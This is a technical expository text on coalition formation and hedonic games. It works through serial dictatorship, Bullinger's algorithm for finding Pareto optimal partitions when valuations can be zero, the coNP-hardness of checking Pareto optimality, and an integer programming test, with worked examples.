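This problem doesn't arise in the three-player game, where trying every order finds all the Pareto optimal partitions. It also doesn't arise when each person receives exactly one object, such as a dormitory room. *Serial dictatorship and Pareto optimality* states that an allocation in that setting is Pareto optimal if and only if some serial dictatorship produces it. *Pareto Optimality in Coalition Formation* (Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein, 2013) shows that this equivalence fails for coalitions, using a four-player game in which serial dictatorship also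 misses $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$. In that game, every player likes any group of three that includes her best, then any pair, then the group of four. Additive valuations can't represent these preferences, because if adding a third player to a pair is always an improvement, every valuation must be positive, and the group of four would be best. The game with values 2, 1 and −10 shows that serial dictatorship can miss Pareto optimal partitions in additively separable games too.

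The harm can be much greater than in this example. Bullinger points out that all but one player may end up in a worst possible coalition, and that the total utility can fall short of the maximum by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose one of twenty employees values each colleague at 1, while the other nineteen value each colleague at −5. If the employee with positive valuations is the first dictator, all twenty end up together. She gets 19 and each of the others gets $19 \times (-5) = -95$, the lowest utility possible for them. The total is −1,786, compared with 0 if everyone works alone. Replacing −5 with ever more negative numbers widens the gap without limit, and the partition is still Pareto optimal.

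### Drawing the order at random

Serial dictatorship is often considered unfair even when it only hands out objects. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, call it "patently unfair", because if everyone wants the same object, all the others envy the person who chooses first. The usual remedy is to draw the order at random. They proved that with a random order and one object per person, nobody's expected value for another person's object is more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times her expected value for her own.

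That guarantee doesn't carry over to coalitions, because players, unlike objects, have preferences about who chooses them. When people take turns choosing rooms, those who choose late do worse because the good rooms are gone. In a hedonic game, even a dictator who chooses late gets at least 0, because she can always be alone. Only players picked by someone else can end up with negative utility. In the four-player game, the player left behind gets 0, while the two players picked get −8 and −9.

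A random order gives each player in that game an equal chance of 3, 0, −8 and −9, so her expected utility is

$$\frac{3 + 0 - 8 - 9}{4} = -3.5.$$

This treats the players equally, and each of the four possible results is Pareto optimal. But every player would prefer being alone, with a certain utility of 0, to the lottery over these results, assuming she judges lotteries by expected utility.

Partitions can be unfair even without negative valuations. In *Mechanism Design for Team Formation*, Wright and Vorobeychik (2015) studied teams of limited size with no negative valuations, so nobody could do worse than alone. They found that a random order of dictators gives highly unequal results. One alternative they proposed is a draft in which players add one teammate at a time instead of choosing a whole team. In their simulations, the draft tended to be fairer than the other methods they tested,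 but it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality.

Unlike serial dictatorship, the draft can also give players a reason to lie about their valuations. In serial dictatorship, if the order doesn't depend on what players report, a player's report matters only when she is a dictator, and then an honest report gets her the best coalition available. Wright and Vorobeychik proved that, in their setting, random serial dictatorship gives players no reason to lie but their draft can.

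### Choosing dictators who gain less

Aziz and colleagues suggest making the result less lopsided by not choosing a dictator who would get an extremely high utility compared with the other available players. They don't give a threshold. The simplest version is to choose the available player with the smallest top utility, which is the sum of that player's positive valuations of other available players.

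In the three-player game, player 1's top utility is 6 and the others' is 3, so player 2 or player 3 goes first and the resulting partition is individually rational. In the four-player game, the modification makes no difference because all four players have a top utility of 3. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that the modified procedure may still produce a partition that is not individually rational.

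The rule can even select the wrong dictator. Take a symmetric game with five players, where

$$v(1,2) = v(1,3) = 1, \qquad v(2,4) = v(3,5) = 5,$$

and every other pair has a valuation of −10. Player 1 has the smallest top utility, 2, compared with 6 for players 2 and 3 and 5 for players 4 and 5. She therefore goes first and takes players 2 and 3, who get $1 - 10 = -9$ each, while players 4 and 5 end up alone. If player 4 goes first and player 5 second, the result is $\{2,4\},\{3,5\},\{1\}$. Player 1 then gets 0 and everyone else gets 5. The rule fails because what a dictator gains says little about what the players she picks will lose.

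The rule also gives players a reason to lie. In the three-player game, suppose player 1 reports that she values each of the others at 1 instead of 3. Her top utility then appears to be 2, so she becomes the first dictator and her true utility rises from 3 to 6. She can do this without misstating her ranking of coalitions, because she changes only the scale of her valuations. A manager who adopts the rule therefore has to trust that employees report honestly and that their scores are comparable.

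A more direct remedy is to give each dictator her favourite coalition among those the other players find acceptable. Aziz and colleagues note in their 2013 paper that this can achieve individual rationality. In the four-player game, player 1 could no longer take both players 2 and 4, so she would choose player 2 alone. Players 3 and 4 would then form the other pair, and everyone would get 2. But the signs of a dictator's valuations are not enough to find her best acceptable coalition, and finding a partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational is NP-hard in general.

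## Finding a Pareto optimal partition when valuations can be zero

In serial dictatorship, each dictator takes the players she values above zero and leaves out those she values below zero. If she values some players at zero, she also needs a rule for them, and no fixed rule works. Suppose player 1 goes first in a two-player game where $v_1(2) = 0$.

- If $v_2(1) = 5$ and player 1 leaves out players she is indifferent to, the result is $\{1\},\{2\}$, with utilities of $(0,0)$. The partition $\{1,2\}$ dominates it, with $(0,5)$.
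- If $v_2(1) = -5$ and player 1 includes players she is indifferent to, the result is $\{1,2\}$, with utilities of $(0,-5)$. The partition $\{1\},\{2\}$ dominates it, with $(0,0)$.

Player 1's valuation is the same in both games, so any rule that uses only the dictator's valuations fails in at least one of them. Replacing each zero with a tiny number leads to the same two failures, since player 1 leaves player 2 out if the number is −0.001 and includes her if it is 0.001. The resulting partition is Pareto optimal for the altered valuations but not for the true ones, because a change that lowers player 1's utility by 0.001 in the altered game doesn't affect it in the real one.

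The missing information is what the other players want. In the 2020 paper on cardinal hedonic games, Bullinger gave an algorithm in which the members of a dictator's coalition decide about the players she is indifferent to. It finds a Pareto optimal partition in polynomial time if the game is mutually indifferent, meaning that

$$v_i(j) = 0 \text{ implies } v_j(i) = 0 \text{ for all } i \ne j.$$

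Every symmetric game meets this condition, and so does every game without zeros. Nonzero valuations can differ, so one player may value another at 5 while the other values them at −3. A manager can expect mutual indifference if employees enter a zero only for colleagues they have never worked with, since having never worked together is always mutual. If a zero can also mean "no strong feelings", the condition may fail.

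### Bullinger's algorithm

The algorithm keeps track of four sets: the available players $A$, the coalition $C$ that is forming, the members $H$ of that coalition who have not yet had a turn, and the players $I$ whom nobody has yet accepted or rejected.

1. Let $A = N$.
2. Pick any player $d$ in $A$ as dictator. Let $C = \{d\} \cup \{j \in A : v_d(j) > 0\}$, let $I = \{j \in A \setminus \{d\} : v_d(j) = 0\}$, and let $H = C \setminus \{d\}$.
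3. While neither $H$ nor $I$ is empty, pick any player $h$ in $H$ and give her a turn. Add every player in $I$ whom she values above zero to both $C$ and $H$. Then remove from $I$ every player whom she does not value at exactly zero, and remove $h$ from $H$.
4. Add $C$ to the partition and remove its members from $A$. If anyone is still available, go back to step 2.

Players whom the coalition rejects, or who are still in $I$ when it closes, remain available for later coalitions. *Computing Desirable Partitions in Coalition Formation Games* (Bullinger, 2020), a short summary of the results, describes the method as serial dictatorship applied again inside each coalition. A member can add or exclude only players to whom the dictator and everyone with an earlier turn are indifferent, so her choice never harms those who chose before her. If no valuation is zero, $I$ is always empty and the algorithm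 is ordinary serial dictatorship.

Take a symmetric game with players $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, where

$$v(a,b) = 2, \quad v(b,c) = 1, \quad v(a,c) = v(a,d) = 0, \quad v(b,d) = v(c,d) = -1.$$

If $a$ goes first and leaves out players she is indifferent to, she takes only $b$. Players $c$ and $d$ dislike each other, so the partition is $\{a,b\},\{c\},\{d\}$, with utilities $(2,2,0,0)$. If she includes them, all four players end up together, with utilities $(2,2,0,-2)$. Bullinger's algorithm works as follows.

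| Step | $C$ | $H$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ becomes dictator and takes $b$ | a, b | b | c, d |
| $b$ brings in $c$ and keeps out $d$ | a, b, c | c | empty |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ closes and $d$ becomes dictator | d | empty | empty |

The result is the partition $\{a,b,c\},\{d\}$, which has utilities $(2,3,1,0)$ and dominates both other partitions. Player $c$ never has a turn because there is nobody left to decide about. In this game, the algorithm finds the same partition whoever goes first.

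The order of turns inside a coalition can also change the outcome. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 all value one another at 1, and player 4 has symmetric valuations of 0 with player 1, 1 with player 2 and −1 with player 3. If player 1 is the first dictator, she takes players 2 and 3. If player 2 goes next, she brings in player 4, and the utilities are $(2,3,1,0)$. If player 3 goes next, she keeps player 4 out, and the utilities are $(2,2,2,0)$. Both partitions are Pareto optimal, so a planner who prefers the more equal one can let player 3 go before player 2.

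The algorithm is as fast as serial dictatorship without ties. When a player has her turn, she is already in $C$, so nobody she considers will later consider her. The algorithm therefore reads at most one of the two valuations between any pair of players.

### Why the result is Pareto optimal

Let $C_1, \dots, C_k$ be the coalitions of the resulting partition $\pi$, in the order they formed. Let $d_t$ be the dictator who started $C_t$, let $A_t$ be the set of players available at that point, and let $I_t$ be the set of players still in $I$ when $C_t$ closed. Every member of $C_t$ values every player in $I_t$ at zero. This is trivial if the turns stopped because $I$ was empty. Otherwise they stopped because $H$ was empty, so every member had already removed from $I$ anyone she didn't value at zero.

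Let $\pi'$ be any partition in which nobody is worse off than in $\pi$. The proof shows that nobody is better off in $\pi'$ either. The main step is to show that, for every $t$,

$$C_t \;\subseteq\; \pi'(d_t) \cap A_t \;\subseteq\; C_t \cup I_t.$$

In words, $\pi'$ keeps the members of $C_t$ together, and the only players from $A_t$ it can add to them are those in $I_t$.

Suppose this is true for all coalitions before $C_t$. Take a player $b$ in $A_t$ who shares a coalition in $\pi'$ with a member $a$ of some earlier coalition $C_s$. Player $b$ was available when $C_s$ formed but did not join it, so by the statement for $C_s$ she is in $I_s$. Hence $v_a(b) = 0$ and, by mutual indifference, $v_b(a) = 0$. The utility of each player in $A_t$ under $\pi'$ therefore depends only on her partners from $A_t$.

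In $\pi$, dictator $d_t$ is with everyone in $A_t$ she likes and nobody she dislikes, which is the best she can do with players from $A_t$. Since she is not worse off in $\pi'$, the same must be true there. Only the placement of the players she values at zero can still differ. The first member to have a turn, $h$, can gain or lose only through these players. In $\pi$, $h$ is with all of them she likes and none she dislikes, so the same must hold in $\pi'$. This argument applies to each later member who has a turn, until only the placement of the players in $I_t$ remains open. The statement therefore holds for $C_t$, and by induction for every coalition.

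In $\pi'$, each member of $C_t$ is with the rest of $C_t$ and possibly some players from $I_t$ or earlier coalitions. She values these extra players at zero, so her utility is the same as in $\pi$. Nobody is better off in $\pi'$, so no partition dominates $\pi$.

Without zeros, the corresponding proof showed that $\pi'$ and $\pi$ are the same partition, but here they may differ. If players 1 and 2 like each other, players 3 and 4 like each other, and all other valuations are zero, then $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$ and $\{1,2,3,4\}$ give everyone the same utility. This example also shows why the statement above covers only players in $A_t$. In Bullinger's printed proof, the statement covers all of $\pi'(d_t)$ whenever $C_t$ has more than one member. That is too strong, because in $\{1,2,3,4\}$ the second dictator shares a coalition with players 1 and 2, who belong to neither $C_2$ nor $I_2$. The weaker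 statement is enough to prove the theorem.

### Players who arrive one at a time

Even in symmetric games, zeros make a Pareto optimal partition harder to find if a planner has to place each player before the next one arrives. Without zeros, serial dictatorship still finds one. Each newcomer joins the coalition of the earliest dictator who likes her, or becomes a dictator if none does.

When valuations can be zero, the right coalition for a player can depend on who arrives later. Suppose players 1 and 2 arrive first and value each other at zero.

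- If the planner puts them together, a third player may arrive who has a symmetric valuation of 1 with player 1 and −1 with player 2. The planner can then reach only $\{1,2,3\}$, with utilities of $(1,-1,0)$, or $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, with $(0,0,0)$. The partition $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ dominates both, with $(1,0,1)$.
- If the planner keeps them apart, the third player may have a symmetric valuation of 1 with both. She can join only one of them or stay alone, and $\{1,2,3\}$ dominates every partition the planner can still reach.

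Bullinger and Romen (2023), in *Stability in Online Coalition Formation*, proved a stronger result for symmetric games with valuations of 1, 0 and −1. Even a planner who makes decisions at random cannot guarantee any fixed positive probability of reaching a Pareto optimal partition.

### One-sided pairs

The proof uses mutual indifference only once, to conclude from $v_a(b) = 0$ that $v_b(a) = 0$. It would be enough to know that $v_b(a) \le 0$, because then $b$ still couldn't gain from being with $a$. As Bullinger notes, the same algorithm therefore works for every game in which

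$$v_i(j) = 0 \text{ implies } v_j(i) \le 0 \text{ for all } i \ne j.$$

This covers the two-player game with $v_1(2) = 0$ and $v_2(1) = -5$. The only obstacle left is a one-sided pair, in which one player likes another who is indifferent to her, as in the game with $v_1(2) = 0$ and $v_2(1) = 5$. If player 1 goes first, she has no partners who could take a turn, so her coalition closes without player 2. The result is $\{1\},\{2\}$, which $\{1,2\}$ dominates. If player 2 goes first, she takes player 1, and the result is $\{1,2\}$, which is Pareto optimal.

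The proof also gives a way to check the result in any game, even one with one-sided pairs. If, for every $t$, no player in $I_t$ likes a member of $C_t$, the partition is Pareto optimal. The check takes less than one pass through the valuations. If it fails, the partition may still be Pareto optimal, but it makes sense to try another order of dictators. If the liking in every one-sided pair comes from the same player, she should go first. She is then in the first coalition, so no player left outside a coalition can have a one-sided liking for one of its members.

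Bullinger suggests that a suitable order exists much more often. We draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever $i$ likes $j$ and $j$ is indifferent to $i$. If the arrows form no directed cycle, we can list the players in a topological order, where every arrow points forward. Bullinger remarks, without proof, that choosing dictators in this order gives a positive result for these games.

The algorithm as printed does not achieve this. Suppose players 1 and 2 both value player 3 at 1 and every other valuation is zero. The only two arrows point to player 3, so there is no cycle.

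| First dictator | Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | {1,3}, {2} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partition $\{1,2,3\}$ gives $(1,1,0)$ and dominates all three, so no order of dictators works. If the claim about games without cycles is true, it needs a different algorithm.

Letting player 2 join $\{1,3\}$ after it closes would fix this example, since she would gain and the others would be no worse off. In other games, though, she may have an alternative that is just as good. If we add a player 4 whom player 2 values at 1 and player 1 values at −1, player 2 can get 1 by joining players 1 and 3 or by pairing with player 4. She can't have both players 3 and 4 without making player 1 worse off. Which option is better for everyone else may depend on players who haven't had a turn yet.

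This problem never arises under mutual indifference, because a coalition's remaining choices are always its current members plus any subset of $I$. With one-sided pairs, a tie can leave two quite different options, and an algorithm that keeps both open every time may have to follow $2^k$ combinations after $k$ ties.

### Cycles of one-sided pairs

If the arrows form a cycle, no order can put every player ahead of all the players she likes who don't like her back. This is sometimes harmless, as when three players sit in a circle and each values the next at 1 and the previous one at 0. Player 1 takes player 2, who brings in player 3, and everyone gets utility 1, the highest possible.

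With five players in a circle, every order can fail. Let each player value the next player at 2, the one after that at −1, and the other two at 0. By symmetry, we can assume player 1 goes first. She takes player 2, rejects player 3, and is indifferent to players 4 and 5. Player 2 then rejects player 4 and is also indifferent to player 5. The coalition $\{1,2\}$ closes without player 5, although player 5 likes player 1.

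What happens next depends on the second dictator.

- If it is player 3, she takes player 4 and rejects player 5. The result is $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5\}$, with utilities of $(2,0,2,0,0)$. Moving player 5 in with players 1 and 2 gives her $2 - 1 = 1$ and costs them nothing.
- If it is player 4, she takes player 5, and both are indifferent to player 3. The result is $\{1,2\},\{4,5\},\{3\}$. Moving player 3 in with players 4 and 5 gives her $2 - 1 = 1$ and costs them nothing.
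- If it is player 5, she is indifferent to players 3 and 4 and ends up alone. Player 3 then takes player 4 if she goes before her, which leads to the same partition as in the first case. Otherwise players 3 and 4 both end up alone, and pairing them would help player 3 and harm nobody.

The partition $\{1,2,5\},\{3,4\}$ is Pareto optimal because its total utility of 5 is the largest possible in this game, but the algorithm never finds it.

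### Where the general case stands

Aziz and colleagues noted that the complexity of finding a Pareto optimal partition under general preferences was open. Bullinger (2020) didn't settle it either, and named the general case as a direction for further research. In *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) describe the problem as solvable in polynomial time "under fairly general assumptions including symmetric valuations", and credit this to the same two lines of work. In May 2026, Pagano and Schlenga still described the positive results on Pareto optimality as covering only restricted classes of games. The general case therefore appears to remain open, with neither a polynomial-time algorithm nor a proof of NP-hardness.

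The known hardness results don't settle whether a Pareto optimal partition can be found quickly when valuations can be zero. Checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, and Bullinger showed that finding a partition that dominates a given one is NP-hard. But both results hold even for symmetric games, where the algorithm above finds a Pareto optimal partition quickly. Bullinger's result does rule out a natural approach, which is to start from any partition and make Pareto improvements until none is left.

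Several options remain when a game contains one-sided pairs. If no valuation is negative, putting everyone together gives each player her highest possible utility. More generally, a polynomial-time test shows whether a game has a perfect partition, in which every player is in one of her top coalitions. The test puts any two players together if at least one likes the other, and merges coalitions that share a member. The resulting partition is perfect, and therefore Pareto optimal, if no player is with someone she dislikes. Otherwise no perfect partition exists, because every merger was necessary to give some player her top utility. The test finds a Pareto optimal partition for the game with two players who both like player 3, but not for the five-player circle, where it puts everyone together and each player is with someone she dislikes.

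When the test fails, the next step is to run Bullinger's algorithm with several orders of dictators and check each result for players in $I_t$ who like a member of $C_t$. If no order passes this check and the game is not too large, integer programming software can look for a partition with the largest total utility, which is Pareto optimal regardless of which valuations are zero.

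## Checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal

A manager who already has a division into teams, perhaps last year's, may want to know whether it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would help someone and harm nobody. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking this is coNP-complete, even when preferences are symmetric and strict. In the same games, serial dictatorship quickly finds a Pareto optimal partition, but usually not the one the manager wants to check.

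### The reduction from Exact Cover

The proof uses an NP-complete problem called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Given a set $R$ whose size is a multiple of 3 and a list $S$ of three-element subsets of $R$, the problem is to decide whether we can choose subsets from $S$ so that each element of $R$ is in exactly one of them. Aziz and colleagues turn each instance of this problem into a game and a partition $\pi$ of its players, such that some partition dominates $\pi$ exactly when the instance has a solution. A fast check for Pareto optimality would therefore solve every instance fast.

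The game has three players $w_s$, $x_s$ and $y_s$ for each subset $s$ in the list and one player $z_r$ for each element $r$. Valuations are symmetric and nonzero.

| Pair | Valuation |
|---|---|
| $w_s$ and $x_s$ | 3 |
| $x_s$ and $y_s$ | 3 |
| any $w$ player and any $y$ player | −1 |
| $y_s$ and $z_r$, if $r$ is in $s$ | 1 |
| any two $z$ players | $1/(\lvert R\rvert-1)$ |
| every other pair | −7 |

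In the partition $\pi$, each $x_s$ is with $y_s$, each $w_s$ is alone, and all the $z$ players are together. Each $w$ player gets utility 0, each $x$ and $y$ player gets 3, and each $z$ player gets 1.

Take $R = \{1,\dots,6\}$ and the subsets 123, 456 and 234. The game has $3 \times 3 + 6 = 15$ players, and two $z$ players value each other at $1/5$. The subsets 123 and 456 solve the puzzle. For each of them, we move $x_s$ from $y_s$ to $w_s$ and put $y_s$ with the three $z$ players for the elements of $s$. The players for 234 stay as they were. The new partition $\pi'$ is

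$$\{w_{123},x_{123}\},\ \{w_{456},x_{456}\},\ \{y_{123},z_1,z_2,z_3\},\ \{y_{456},z_4,z_5,z_6\},\ \{x_{234},y_{234}\},\ \{w_{234}\}.$$

| Players | Utility in $\pi$ | Utility in $\pi'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_{123}$, $w_{456}$ | 0 | 3 |
| $w_{234}$ | 0 | 0 |
| each $x$ player | 3 | 3 |
| each $y$ player | 3 | 3 |
| each $z$ player | 1 | 1.4 |

Each $z$ player loses three partners worth 0.2 each but gains a $y$ player worth 1, so her utility rises to $1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$. No player is worse off, so $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$. The same construction works for any puzzle with a solution.

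### Why only a solution to the puzzle helps

Now let $\pi'$ be any partition that dominates $\pi$. We can read a solution to the puzzle off it.

1. No two players who value each other at −7 are together in $\pi'$. Every such pair includes a $w$, $x$ or $y$ player. The positive valuations of a $w$ player add up to 3, and those of an $x$ or $y$ player to 6. A single partner at −7 would therefore leave her with at most −4 or −1, which is less than she has in $\pi$.
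2. Each $x_s$ needs a utility of at least 3, and her only possible partners are $w_s$ and $y_s$. She cannot have both, because $y_s$ would then get $3 - 1 = 2$. So her coalition is either $\{x_s,y_s\}$ or $\{w_s,x_s\}$.
3. If it is $\{x_s,y_s\}$, then $w_s$ has to be alone, because she dislikes everyone except $x_s$. All three players get the same as in $\pi$.
4. If it is $\{w_s,x_s\}$, then $y_s$ can reach 3 only with the three $z$ players for the elements of $s$ and nobody else.

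Let $S'$ be the collection of subsets for which step 4 applies. If $S'$ were empty, every $w$, $x$ and $y$ player would have the same utility as before, and the $z$ players, with only one another for company, could get at most 1. Nobody would be better off, so $S'$ contains at least one subset. Its members do not overlap, since each $z$ player is in only one coalition. If they missed some element $r$, then $z_r$ would have no $y$ player with her and at least three fewer $z$ players than before, so she would get at most

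$$\frac{|R|-4}{|R|-1} < 1.$$

Each element therefore belongs to exactly one subset in $S'$, so $S'$ solves the puzzle. If the subsets missed an element, the leftover $z$ players would lose. The printed proof is wrong that the other $y$ players would lose, since they can stay with their $x$ partners.

Improvements can be rare. The fifteen players in the example have 1,382,958,545 partitions, but only $\pi$ itself and the partition shown above leave nobody worse off than in $\pi$. If we replace the subset 456 with 256, every element is still in some subset, but the puzzle has no solution, so $\pi$ is Pareto optimal.

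Multiplying all valuations by $|R|-1$ turns them into integers between $-7(|R|-1)$ and $3(|R|-1)$ without changing any player's ranking. The problem is therefore coNP-complete even when the numbers are small, which makes it strongly coNP-complete.

Serial dictatorship easily finds a Pareto optimal partition in the original fifteen-player game. If the three $w$ players choose first and then $y_{123}$, $y_{456}$ and $y_{234}$, each $w_s$ takes $x_s$, the next two dictators take three $z$ players each, and $y_{234}$ ends up alone. This doesn't settle whether $\pi$ is Pareto optimal, because $y_{234}$ gets 0 in this partition and 3 in $\pi$. Moving $w_{234}$ to the end of the order gives the partition that dominates $\pi$, because $x_{234}$ is then still available when $y_{234}$ chooses. But to know that this order is the right one, we need to know which subsets solve the puzzle.

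### The coalition of all players

*Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* shows that checking Pareto optimality remains coNP-complete even when the partition puts all players in one coalition. The proof uses the problem of splitting positive whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_k$, with sum $W$, into two groups with equal sums. The game has players $p_1$, $p_2$, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and one player $m_i$ for each number $a_i$.

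- Each $p$ player values each $q$ player at $W/2$ and each $m_i$ at $a_i$.
- The two $p$ players value each other at $-W$, as do the two $q$ players.
- All other valuations are zero.

When all players are in one coalition, each $p$ player gets $W$, each $q$ player gets $-W$ and the others get 0. If the numbers are 3, 2 and 1, then $W = 6$. We can put $p_1$ with $q_1$ and the player for 3, and $p_2$ with $q_2$ and the players for 2 and 1. Each $p$ player still gets $3 + 3 = 6$, while each $q$ player goes from −6 to 0.

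With the numbers 4, 1 and 1, no equal split exists, and no partition dominates the coalition of all players. If the $p$ players stay together, each needs every other player in their coalition to reach $W$. If they separate, the $q$ and $m$ players are worth $2W$ to them in total, so each $p$ player must get exactly $W$. That requires either an equal split or giving one $p$ player both $q$ players and the other all the $m$ players, which makes nobody better off.

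The hardness also holds without zeros. Let the $q$ players value every $p$ and $m$ player at 1, and let the $m$ players value everyone at −1. An equal split still dominates the coalition of all players because the $m$ players gain from being in a smaller group and the $q$ players do not lose. Putting both $q$ players with the same $p$ player now harms the $q$ players, who still have each other but lose partners they like. The check is therefore also coNP-complete for the coalition of all players under strict preferences, although these valuations are not symmetric. In both versions, the proof shows only weak hardness, because splitting numbers equally is difficult only when they have many digits.

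Some cases are easy to check. For example, if preferences are strict and at least one player likes everyone, the coalition of all players is Pareto optimal, because that player prefers it to every other coalition.

### Where checking is easier

Checking takes polynomial time in some other hedonic games, such as roommate games, in which players accept only coalitions of one or two. The method in Aziz and colleagues' 2013 paper first loosens the preferences so that each player is indifferent among all coalitions at least as good as her current one. The given partition is then perfect, meaning that every player is in one of her top coalitions. The next step is to check, for each player in turn, whether a perfect partition still exists if she alone must get a coalition better than her current one. If none exists for any player, the given partition is Pareto optimal for the original preferences.

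Additively separable games also have a fast test for perfect partitions, but Bullinger points out that the loosened preferences may no longer be additively separable. In the three-player game with $v(1,2) = v(1,3) = 3$ and $v(2,3) = -7$, suppose we check $\{1,2\},\{3\}$. Player 1 has 3, so loosening makes her indifferent among $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, all of which she prefers to being alone. Valuations that produced these ties would have to satisfy

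$$v_1(2) = v_1(3) = v_1(2) + v_1(3),$$

so both would be zero, and she would be indifferent to being alone too.

### Short proofs for and against

One can show that a partition is not Pareto optimal by presenting another that dominates it. A quick way to look for one is to check whether any player would gain by joining another coalition or being alone, without harming anyone in the coalition she leaves or joins. A partition with no such move is contractually individually stable. *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a partition in any additively separable game, whether or not some valuations are zero.

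A partition can pass this test without being Pareto optimal. In the fifteen-player game, no single move improves $\pi$. For instance, if $w_s$ joins $x_s$ and $y_s$, then $y_s$ loses 1, and if $y_s$ leaves, then $x_s$ loses 3. The partition that dominates $\pi$ changes the coalitions of twelve players at once.

There is sometimes also a short proof that a partition is Pareto optimal. Under strict preferences, the proof can be a list of dictators, each of whom gets her top coalition among the players still available. We can find such a list, if there is one, by repeatedly removing from the partition a coalition that one of its members likes best among all coalitions of the remaining players.

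We can remove suitable coalitions in any order. If a coalition is some member's top choice, it will still be her top choice after we remove other coalitions, since she loses access only to players she didn't want. The procedure therefore never has to backtrack, and it runs in polynomial time.

The partition is Pareto optimal if the procedure removes all of its coalitions, but the test is inconclusive if the procedure stops earlier. For example, with the subsets 123, 256 and 234, the partition $\pi$ is Pareto optimal, but the procedure cannot remove any coalition, because every $w$ player would want to add $x_s$, every $x$ player $w_s$, every $y$ player some $z$ players, and every $z$ player at least one $y$ player.

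Another sufficient condition uses weights. If positive weights $\lambda_i$ exist for which $\pi$ has the largest possible value of

$$\sum_{i \in N} \lambda_i\, u_i(\pi),$$

then $\pi$ is Pareto optimal, because a partition that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum. This holds under weak preferences too. The weights must all be positive, since a player with weight zero could gain without changing the sum.

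Under strict preferences, this condition holds for every partition that dictators can produce. To show this, we give each dictator a weight so much larger than the next one's that later dictators' gains can't outweigh her loss, and give everyone else a tiny weight. The condition also holds for some partitions that dictators can't produce. In the four-player game with values 2, 1 and −10, no order of dictators produces $\{1,2\},\{3,4\}$, but this partition is Pareto optimal because its total of 8 is the largest possible, so it satisfies the condition with equal weights.

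Some Pareto optimal partitions fail both conditions. This happens in the three-player game with $v_1(2) = v_2(1) = 2$, $v_1(3) = v_3(1) = 2$, $v_2(3) = 3$ and $v_3(2) = -3$.

| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ is Pareto optimal, since every other partition makes someone worse off. The average of the players' utilities under $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ is $(3, 2.5, 0.5)$, which is higher for every player than under $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, so at least one of those two partitions has a larger weighted sum whatever the weights. Dictators can't produce $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ either, because player 1 or 2 would take everyone if choosing first, and player 3 would take player 1.

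A better kind of certificate probably won't close this gap. If every Pareto optimal partition had a short proof checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect.

### An exact test by integer programming

Integer programming software can settle the question for many games of moderate size. For each pair of players, let $t_{ij} = t_{ji}$ be 1 if $i$ and $j$ are together and 0 if they are not. To test a partition $\pi$, we solve

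$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i<j} \big(v_i(j) + v_j(i)\big)\, t_{ij}$$

subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
t_{ij} + t_{jk} - t_{ik} &\le 1 && \text{for all } i<j<k,\\
t_{ij} - t_{jk} + t_{ik} &\le 1 && \text{for all } i<j<k,\\
-t_{ij} + t_{jk} + t_{ik} &\le 1 && \text{for all } i<j<k,\\
\sum_{j \ne i} v_i(j)\, t_{ij} &\ge u_i(\pi) && \text{for every } i \in N,\\
t_{ij} &\in \{0,1\} && \text{for all } i<j.
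\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the total utility. The first three lines are the transitivity constraints, which ensure that if $i$ is with $j$ and $j$ is with $k$, then $i$ is with $k$. The fourth line requires that no player be worse off. Without that line, this is the standard program for dividing the points of a weighted network into groups. Letchford and Sørensen (2024) credit the standard program to Marcotorchino in *New Facets of the Clique Partitioning Polytope*.

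The partition $\pi$ is Pareto optimal if and only if the maximum total utility equals the total utility of $\pi$. The constraints allow exactly the partitions in which nobody is worse off than in $\pi$, including $\pi$ itself. If one of these has a larger total, someone is better off in it than in $\pi$, so it dominates $\pi$. If none does, nobody is better off in any of them, so no partition dominates $\pi$. This argument works with or without zero valuations.

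When the test fails, the solution is a counterexample that is itself Pareto optimal, because any partition that dominated it would also meet the constraints and have a larger total. The manager can therefore use it as a replacement without checking it further.

In the three-player game with values 3, 3 and −7, testing the partition into single players means maximising $6t_{12} + 6t_{13} - 14t_{23}$ with every utility at least 0. Without the transitivity constraints, the maximum would be at $t_{12} = t_{13} = 1$ and $t_{23} = 0$, which puts player 1 with players 2 and 3 but does not put those two together. The constraint $t_{12} + t_{13} - t_{23} \le 1$ rules this out. The maximum is then 6, for example at $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, so the partition into single players fails the test. If we test $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ instead, player 2's constraint $3t_{12} - 7t_{23} \ge 3$ allows no other partition, so the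 maximum equals the partition's current total of 6 and it passes.

For $n$ players, the program has $n(n-1)/2$ variables, $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ transitivity constraints and $n$ constraints that stop any player from losing. Fifteen players require 105 variables, 1,365 transitivity constraints and 15 constraints against losses, and twenty players require 190, 3,420 and 20. If all valuations are whole numbers, any improvement raises the total by at least 1, so the software can stop once it finds a larger total than $\pi$'s or proves that no total is larger by 1 or more.

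Solvers usually get such bounds by first allowing the variables to take values between 0 and 1. Extra constraints that hold for every partition can tighten the bounds without changing the answer. One that Letchford and Sørensen list implies, for any four players,

$$t_{12} + t_{13} + t_{14} - t_{23} - t_{24} - t_{34} \le 1.$$

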